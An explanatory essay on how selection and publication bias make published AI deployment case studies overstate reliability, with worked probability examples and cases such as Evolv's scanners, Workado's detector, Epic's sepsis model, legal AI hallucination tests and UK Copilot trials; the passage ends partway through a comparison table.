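# Selection effects in published AI deployment case studies and miscalibrated beliefs about reliability

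## Why published AI success stories are a biased sample

A deployment case study is a published account of how one organisation used an AI system in real work and what resulted. Software vendors publish them as customer stories, governments as announcements, and university researchers as papers. Outsiders learn most of what they know about AI in everyday use from these case studies, because the organisations that run the systems keep most of their records private. But an organisation has more reason to write about a project that worked than one that failed, so readers hear about successes more often than failures.

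Suppose a hospital manager is thinking of buying software that drafts replies to patients' letters, and she finds twenty case studies on the vendor's website, all favourable. She wants to know the software's reliability, meaning how often it does its task correctly under the conditions in which her own staff would use it. The strength of the case studies as evidence depends on how many hospitals tried the software, a figure she cannot find on the website. If 22 hospitals tried it, the case studies cover nearly all of them, but if 400 did, they cover only a twentieth, selected by the vendor. The missing figure is the denominator, the total number of deployments (or tasks, or miles driven) from which the reported successes or failures come.

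Published AI success stories are subject to a selection effect, meaning that the cases a reader sees are not a random draw from all cases. This is survivorship bias when failed or abandoned cases have dropped out of view, as when a vendor surveys its current customers and so misses everyone who cancelled. It is publication bias when the direction of a result affects whether anyone publishes it. Both biases worsen the reader's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities she gives to outcomes match how often they happen. A manager can read only true accounts and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving a purchase a 90% chance of working when 40% of such purchases work.

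### Where a deployment can drop out of view

The filtering starts with the choice to deploy. Organisations that expect a tool to suit them tend to adopt it first, and they are often right. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured this effect in 111 randomised trials of energy-saving programmes that the company Opower ran for American utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites, made with detailed household data, substantially overstated what the programme achieved at the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had been more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Allcott also found that utilities targeted heavy energy users first, so the effect shrank as they extended the programme to everyone else. The first ten sites gave misleading results even though randomised trials are far better evidence than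 customer stories. Early buyers of AI software are probably no more typical than those early utilities.

Many AI systems never reach a first user. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied both non-development (an organisation decides against building a proposed system) and abandonment (it stops building or using one). They reviewed about 160 sources and sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal worries. Some reasons bear directly on reliability, such as a model that performed too poorly or a pilot that few people used, but many do not, such as a client losing interest, priorities changing, or outsourcing turning out to be cheaper. A vanished project is therefore not always a case of AI doing its job badly. The abandonments that become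 public are also unrepresentative. According to Chappidi and Singh, an earlier study of 40 public cases dealt mainly with systems that organisations withdrew after deployment because of actual or feared harm.

After deploying an AI system, a team has to decide whether to measure how well it works. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners who build AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert opinion or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system in use. Many of these tasks have no benchmark, so the teams were not necessarily careless. But working without benchmarks leaves measurement optional, and a team that can already see its tool working has more reason to collect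 the numbers.

An organisation's decision to continue with a project filters the sample again. Pan and colleagues cut their 306 survey responses to the 86 that explicitly concerned systems in production or in a pilot. This makes sense for a study of how working agents are built, and they also published the unfiltered data. But among practitioners who had compared their agent with an alternative (ordinary software, or people doing the work), 83% preferred the agent. An organisation that ran the same comparison and preferred the alternative would usually have no agent in production to answer questions about, so the percentage would be high even if agents lost most such comparisons.

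Publication also depends on consent. The teams in that study accepted or declined interviews according to company policy, and those that accepted are identified only by code numbers. A vendor's customer story usually requires the customer to let the vendor use its name. A hospital embarrassed by its letter-drafting tool has little to gain from agreeing, and the vendor has no reason to ask.

Even when a deployment gets through all of this, its case study reports only a few chosen measurements. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners with deployed agents, and 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for using them, 72% gave fewer hours of human work, and 12% gave reduced risk. Teams they interviewed could measure productivity by timing the same job with and without the agent, but establishing a reduction in risk takes a long period of validation. A case study written in the first months will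 therefore tend to report the hours saved and omit whether costly mistakes became more common.

A success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from average accuracy and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of its measures of consistency takes an agent's success rate p on repeated attempts at the same task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both would appear in a customer story as "80% success", but staff could learn to route work around only the second agent's failures, because they always occur on the same tasks.

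Choosing which metrics to report can also make a chance result look like a success. Suppose a tool changes nothing and a team tracks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve by accident. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team reports only that measure, the tool will seem to have worked.

Finally, published results depend on when someone chooses to report them. Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021) point out in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* that managers have an incentive to disclose good news immediately and delay bad news. Reporting early also makes AI systems look more reliable because rare failures take time to occur. A system with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any given week has a 78% chance of getting through a twelve-week pilot without one, but only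 a 35% chance of getting through a full year.

### From true odds to published odds

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Suppose organisations carry out N deployments and a share p of them succeed. Each success has a probability δ of reaching publication, and each failure has a probability π. Readers can then expect to see N × p × δ successes and N × (1 − p) × π failures. Dividing one by the other gives the published odds, the number of successes in print for each failure in print:

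published odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [δ / π]

The left-hand bracket is the true odds of success. The right-hand bracket is the relative publication probability, the chance that a success is published divided by the chance that a failure is. Hirshleifer and Plotkin use the same ratio, which they write β, in a model of firms that watch one another's projects, and they state the result as a share: observers see successes in a fraction p / (p + (1 − p)/β) of the visible cases. (Economists have a more general version, in which, as in Andrews and Kasy (2017), *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, the chance of publication can be any function of a study's result.)

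In a hypothetical set of 100 AI deployments, 40 succeed and 60 fail. Half of the successes get a published case study, but only 5% of the failures do. Readers therefore see 20 successes and 3 failures, a success rate of 87%, when the true rate is 40%. Because successes are 10 times as likely to be published (0.50/0.05), the odds of success among published cases are 10 times the true odds, or about 6.7 (20/3) instead of 0.67 (40/60).

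The number of deployments, N, cancels out of the formula. A thousand deployments filtered in the same way would yield 200 published successes and 30 published failures, so the published success rate would still be 87%. More case studies reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias, so the number of customer stories on a website should not reassure anyone.

The filter also squeezes good and mediocre products together, as the following calculations from the formula make plain.

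| True success rate | Published share of successes, if successes are twice as likely to appear | Published share, if they are ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 98% |

With a ratio of ten, a product that works for 80% of its customers has a published success rate only 11 points higher than one that works for 40%. The bias is worse on a vendor's own website. If the vendor never publishes a failure, π is zero, and all twenty stories on the page will be favourable whether the software satisfied 90% of its 400 customers or only the 5% whose stories appear there.

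A reader who knows how many deployments there were can also learn from the ones that go unreported. In the example, 77 of the 100 deployments went unpublished. Twenty of those succeeded and 57 failed, so an unreported deployment had a 26% chance of having succeeded, compared with 40% for all deployments. In Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model, a rational observer makes this kind of inference and lowers her estimate whenever a known project goes unreported. Observers who treat a filtered sample as random, which Hirshleifer and Plotkin call selection neglect, infer nothing from the missing reports.

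Several mild filters in a row can make successful deployments ten times as likely as failures to be published. Before a deployment reaches print, the organisation has to measure it, then keep it going, then agree to discuss it. The probabilities of passing each stage multiply, so if successes are a little over twice as likely as failures to pass each one, they are about ten times as likely to pass all three.

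The formula takes the set of deployments as given, so it cannot correct for early adopters being unusually well suited to the tool. It also assumes that every published success was a success. If a flattering metric or an early cut-off date makes ten of the sixty failures look like successes, and authors publish them at the rate for successes, the share of published accounts that report success rises from 87% to 91%. Five of those reported successes were actually failures.

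### Selection among honest pilots

Published success stories can mislead even when every organisation runs its pilot competently and reports it honestly. Suppose a system makes an error on 2% of tasks, and twenty organisations each try it on 100 tasks. Each pilot has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of having no errors. The chance that at least one organisation sees no errors is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or 94%, and on average between two and three will. Across all 2,000 tasks, the system would make about 40 errors. But if only the organisations with perfect records publish their results, readers will see an error rate of zero instead of 2%.

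The rule of three is a standard safeguard against reading too much into a clean record. After n independent tasks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true error rate is r, the chance of no errors in n tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives r of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when enthusiasts for endoscopic surgery were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advised using it for n above 30. For a clean pilot of 100 tasks, the upper limit is 3%, so the result is consistent with the true rate of 2%.

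After 100 tasks with no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, but it assumes that nobody picked the pilot because it had no errors. If the pilot is the best of twenty, the limit is instead the error rate that would still give a 5% chance of at least one pilot with no errors. That rate is about 6%, double the usual limit. "No errors in 100 tasks" therefore supports a weaker conclusion when the pilot was picked from twenty, and a reader cannot tell from that statement whether it was.

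### Aircraft, file drawers and failed firms

The best-known early example of this reasoning is the wartime work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, the American military wanted to armour its bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice on where to put armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, a member of the group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had assumed hits fell evenly over the plane.

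*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of Wald's memoranda, works through an example with 400 planes. Of these, 320 returned without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, and 8 with between three and five. The other 20 were lost. The example assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit is equally dangerous. If q is the chance of surviving a hit, a plane survives two hits with probability q², so the 20 planes that returned with two hits represent 20/q² planes that would have had two hits if the bullets had been harmless. The corresponding figures for each number of hits must add up to the 80 planes that were hit, including the 20 that were lost. This is true when q is 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

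Someone who inspected only the planes that returned with hits would have found 60 of them, all of which had survived. Wald could also account for the planes that were lost because he knew how many had taken off. The hospital manager has twenty case studies but doesn't know how many deployments were attempted.

Psychology journals have had the same problem. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) described an extreme possibility in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95%, which found nothing, sit in laboratory file drawers. He did not claim that things were this bad, but he showed how to calculate how many unseen null results would overturn a published finding. AI deployments are harder to assess in one respect, because an organisation that drops a tool after six weeks without measuring anything doesn't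 even have an unpublished study to count.

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) is the classic treatment of this bias in business. Managers learn by watching other firms, but they can watch only the ones that survived. Denrell showed that undersampling failure misleads people about which practices work, as well as making them too optimistic. Risky practices that are unrelated to performance among all firms can appear to improve it among the survivors.

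In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals let the letter-drafting software send replies only after a nurse has read them, and each saves 50 hours a month. Ten others let it send replies unread. Five of these save 100 hours each, and the other five have a serious incident that wipes out their savings and leads them to cancel the contract. The average saving is 50 hours in both groups. But among hospitals still using the software, those that dropped the nurse's check save 100 hours and those that kept it save 50, so anyone who collects stories from current customers will conclude that the check is a waste of time. Riskier practices produce more very good and very bad results, and a sample of current customers leaves out the very bad ones. Denrell concluded that observers of surviving firms will think unreliable practices are better than reliable ones.

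Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar where a speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for their persistence and for winning support from sceptics. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. In later work, Denrell argued that the highest performers may owe their position to self-reinforcing luck and need not be the most able.

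### What a selected case study can still show

A truthful case study is still useful. Even one shows that a system did a given job at least once in a real workplace, which is enough to answer doubts about whether it could be done at all. Selection cannot undermine that conclusion, because it doesn't depend on how often the system succeeds.

Case studies also describe how teams built and ran their systems. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, that 70% of teams used off-the-shelf models without retraining them, and that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A team planning its own agent can save some work by copying these practices, but the figures don't show that the practices caused the success. According to Krakovsky, Denrell used to tell his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Simple designs and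 human checks are much more plausible causes of success than toothbrushing, but to show that they made the difference, we would need to know how many failed agents had them too, and a sample of working systems leaves those agents out.

Selection makes some findings more credible. When Pan and colleagues asked about the main difficulties in development, reliability was the top answer, and the people who gave it had systems in use. People whose agents had proved too unreliable to deploy were mostly absent from the sample, so if anything, the survey understates the difficulty. Similarly, when a vendor's customer admits a drawback in an otherwise glowing story, readers can give it more weight than the praise around it, because every filter described above works against publishing drawbacks.

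## Vendor claims compared with outside tests

### How a vendor makes a customer story

The vendor controls most of the steps in making a customer story. Its marketing staff usually begin by asking the sales team which customers are happy, so customers who are struggling with the product are rarely interviewed. A writer working for the vendor then interviews someone at the customer, often the manager who argued for buying the software, and drafts the text. The customer's press office and lawyers review the draft before publication, mainly to protect the customer's reputation and secrets. Either side can cut a sentence about failures, neither has much reason to keep one, and nobody involved is responsible for checking how often the software is right.

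Published case studies often report how much work the software has handled, as well as the hours it saved. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts hospital notes, announced that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of inpatients' care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That count shows heavy use but doesn't measure accuracy. The hospitals may not know how accurate the summaries are either, because someone has to compare a summary with the patient's record to find an error.

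Contracts can also keep bad results from being published, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmarks in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. Researchers who are not customers can have trouble getting access at all. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research software, reports that Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to one of its tools. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in their questions by hand.

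### Evolv's two test reports

A vendor can shape an outside test much as it can shape a customer story. Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that check people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals for weapons. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, Evolv told customers that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

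The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanners at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report of the results and called it validation by a "fully independent third party". It withheld a 52-page version, which the trade publication IPVM obtained in 2022 through a mistaken release of public records. The longer version showed that the scanners caught most guns but only 58% of knives, NBC Chicago reported. Emails and drafts obtained by IPVM show that Evolv executives influenced the test criteria, edited the report through many drafts and asked for certain results to be removed. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* adds that Evolv paid for the test without disclosing it.

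Most gaps between a vendor's figure and an outsider's have several possible explanations. Here, both reports described the same machines on the same test, so the only explanation is that someone left out the knife result. The public version gave averages, including an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, and a good average can easily include a result of 58%.

Evolv also said that the test confirmed what hundreds of customers and 200 million visitors already knew from experience. But visitors know only how quickly they got through the gate, not how many knives the scanner missed. Schools don't know either, because guards search only the people whom the scanner stops. In October 2022, someone stabbed a student at one school with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC's complaint put the resulting false alarm rate at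 50%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 and warned customers that it would still miss some knives, would raise more false alarms and might need extra staff. The settlement the FTC proposed in November 2024 bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Those contracts generally ran for several years, so a school could have stayed on the list of current customers after losing faith in the scanners.

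### Workado's accuracy figure

Workado sold access to a detector of AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on equal numbers of research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and posted all the results online. The 98.3% figure was the result for academic text, but Workado advertised it to marketers, who would mostly be checking text such as blog posts and advertising copy. The model's best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%.

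Reports of the case often give a lower figure, 53%, because the FTC announced that independent testing had shown an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose content. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic passages that the model detected. Accuracy also counts the human-written passages that it correctly left unflagged. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of each kind of passage, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human-written ones, since the average of 96 and 53 is 74.5. The FTC compared the detector to a coin toss, which is fair for an editor trying to catch AI-written copy. But on these assumptions the model wrongly flagged about one in 25 human-written passages, while a coin toss would have flagged half of them.

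The "independent" testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model themselves. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep on file.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software in more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate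 than claimed*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%). It caught the other 843 cases, so about one alert in eight was correct.

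Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard even if it flags sepsis only after clinicians already suspect it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but didn't use the definition that matters to patients.

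According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The objection about the threshold applies to the alerts but not to the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because a model fitted to one hospital's records can lose accuracy in another.

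The two sides even used the same number for opposite purposes. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers pointed out that these were only 7% of all the sepsis patients, and Epic replied that they were 183 people whom staff might otherwise have missed. (Jercich's article turned the 7% into a share of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which is a different and much more damning statistic.)

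Michigan was only one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results for Epic's first model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's own range. So the model could reach Epic's figure in some hospitals under some definitions, but it would be a mistake to expect that in all of them.

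### Legal research tools without hallucinations

Some AI legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes, then use a language model to write an answer with citations from the results. Lawyers worry that these models will hallucinate, or make up false statements. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that the search step cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

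Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. They publicly registered the questions before the test so that they could not keep only the ones the software got wrong. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited a source that supported it, and as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

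| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

In the last column, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally trustworthy, but Ask Practical Law AI often gave no complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. Per thousand words, the hallucination rates of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI were much closer than the table suggests.

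LexisNexis could defend its slogan only by defining a hallucination-free citation narrowly, as a working link to a real case. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI supplied a real case by a different judge. The citation met LexisNexis's definition, but the answer would still have misled a lawyer who relied on it. When the company released a second version of the tool, it said that its promise was "not perfection" but that linked citations would be hallucination-free.

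Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool only after they had published their first results without it. *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (LawSites, 2024) reports that the expanded study found the tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters may have had other reasons for refusing earlier, since it was then selling the tool only to law firms. Still, it would have been right to take the refusals as a mildly bad sign about the tool.

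The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues warn that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers meet hallucinations in ordinary use, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. Hard questions are still a fair test of a promise that hallucinations never happen, because one counterexample refutes it. Settling whether the rate is "nearly zero" would require a random sample of lawyers' real questions. But those questions would have to be very easy for the rate to fall from 33% to nearly zero, and the failures included bar exam questions as well as exotic ones.

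These results are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and a version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel released that August. More recent evidence comes from Vals AI's *VLAIR*. In July 2025 the company put 200 questions contributed by law firms (one later discarded) to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The score combines accuracy with the quality of sources and presentation, so it cannot be compared with the hallucination rates above to measure progress.

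But Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that "all the market leaders" were missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one big vendor took part and then decided against publication. It suggests respectable reasons for withdrawing, for example that a product could have improved in the three months between the test and the report, but also that a famous brand has more to lose from coming second by 1%. The published results therefore don't show how well the tools most lawyers use perform, and the remaining products may be better than those withdrawn.

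Tests have not kept up with new products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different things, so each covers only particular tools on particular tasks. Meanwhile, vendors are advertising new functions. LexisNexis now advertises surveys of the law in all fifty states, done in minutes instead of weeks, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) observes that the company gives few technical details. Every participant in the Vals AI test, including the lawyers, struggled with the one fifty-state question. One question is very weak evidence, and Vals AI thought that a workflow built for such surveys should do much better, but the result is a reason to ask for a test before believing the advertisement.

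### Pieces and the unmeasured error rate

The Pieces case differs from the others because nobody outside the company has published a measurement to compare with its claim. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said that Paxton's press release misrepresented their agreement, which carried no financial penalty. Paxton's office gave no corrected rate and did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated.

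Such a claim is hard to support. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Physicians would need 25,000 hours to check that many at five minutes each.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it uses a cheaper method. Its system draws summaries at random, a second AI compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those. The random draw is a strength, and better practice than most customer stories describe. But the physician sees only what the second AI flags. If it catches half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured rate, and if it catches a tenth, the true rate is ten times as high. Physicians would have to read a large sample of the summaries that the second AI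 passed to find out what share it catches.

The agreement requires Pieces to disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them whenever it uses them in marketing. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Either would be more useful to a hospital than the attorney general's phrase "likely inaccurate". Until Pieces does one or the other, the claim is best treated as unverified. Even if it is true, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations.

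### Telling the causes apart

A vendor's advertised figure may differ from an outside test's because the vendor tested different patients or documents, defined errors differently, or got lucky, so a gap does not prove that the vendor hid anything. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a definition by scoring the same predictions in two ways. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did this with the second version of Epic's model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the University of Michigan, the model's AUROC was 0.82 when they judged each hospital stay as a whole and 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Neither figure is wrong, so a vendor who reports the first and a critic who reports the second will appear to disagree about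 the software when they have only measured it differently.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the patients by keeping the definition fixed and comparing hospitals. The same study did this across four health systems, and the AUROC per stay ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived in the emergency department, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward. Vendors do not always check for this kind of variation. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of the documentation for twelve Epic models, which found that only a third had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data.

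Luck matters when a vendor picks its best result. Suppose a tool handles 80% of documents correctly, and ten customers each test it on 100 documents. Chance alone will typically move each result about 4 percentage points above or below 80%, and the best of the ten will typically be about 86%. If the vendor advertises that figure, the next customer should still expect 80%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme result is partly luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next test.

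Larger tests reduce this problem. With 1,000 documents per customer, the best of the ten results would typically be about 82%. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in Epic's first model because the Michigan study was large enough to estimate the model's AUROC at between 0.62 and 0.64. But larger tests don't help when performance really differs between sites. A vendor that advertised the 0.92 from the best of the four health systems would be honestly quoting a precise measurement, even though the average across the four was 0.87.

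Selective reporting is the hardest cause to demonstrate from outside, because an outsider has to know what the vendor left out. In the Evolv case someone released the longer report by mistake, and in the Workado case the students had put all their results online. Without such disclosures, an outsider can see the gap between the vendor's claim and outside tests but not the results the vendor discarded. A buyer can at least ask for a list of every test the vendor has run, including the unfavourable ones, and for the number of sites behind the best figure.

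### Which products get tested

These cases do not show how far vendors' claims are from reality on average, because regulators and researchers do not choose products at random. The FTC issues a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law. Magesh and colleagues chose legal research tools partly because the vendors were making bold claims about them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vendors exaggerate, and that investigators examine half of these but only 2% of the 900 honest vendors. They will examine 50 vendors that exaggerate and 18 that do not, and a reader who generalizes from their findings will conclude that about 74% of vendors exaggerate, when only 10% do.

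Tests that vendors can withdraw from before publication are biased in the opposite direction from the FTC's cases. Averaging the FTC's cases with the Vals AI scores would therefore mix two biased samples, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel. Estimating the average gap between vendor claims and test results would require testing a random sample of all products on sale, whether or not their vendors agreed.

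### An outside test that confirmed a vendor's claim

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can fit it to their own past records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then evaluated the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. One result was just below Epic's range, one was within it and two were above it. Wong and Singh, two of the researchers, had also worked on the critical 2021 study, so bias in Epic's favor seems unlikely.

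The new model also beat the old one at every site. The old model's performance on the same patients again varied widely by hospital, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites had tuned the new model to their own records before using it. The result therefore supports Epic's argument that tuning matters, but it does not show how the new model performs without tuning.

One reason for caution about the agreement is that staff could see the model's alerts during the study. An alert may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. A silent trial, in which staff do not see the output, would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring.

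The study also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. That excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

A hospital needs to know much more than a model's AUROC, even when that figure has been confirmed. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the twelve hours before sepsis began.

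## Government trials, showcases and cancelled projects

A government department that tries an AI tool pays for the software instead of earning from it. Auditors and members of parliament can question what it publishes, and in Britain anyone can request unpublished records under freedom-of-information law. As a result, British departments have published results that a vendor would probably have cut from a customer story. But ministers want their AI plans to look successful, and they choose which figures to announce and which projects to showcase.

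### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a user's files. In late 2024 the British government gave licences to 20,000 staff at 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the overall results. Two participating departments also evaluated their own use: the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

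| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549, none for frontline staff |
| Who got them | Staff at 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and colleagues' nominees, first come, first served |
| Whose answers counted | 7,115 survey respondents | 300 people who kept a diary and consented to its analysis | 1,716 survey respondents |
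| Main measure | Users' estimates of minutes saved per day | Users' estimates for each task over a week | Staff's own reports of time on eight tasks |
| Comparison group | None | None for the diaries; a few non-users for interviews and timed tasks | 2,535 staff without licences |
| Publicised result | 26 minutes saved per day | Time savings, but no evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved per day |

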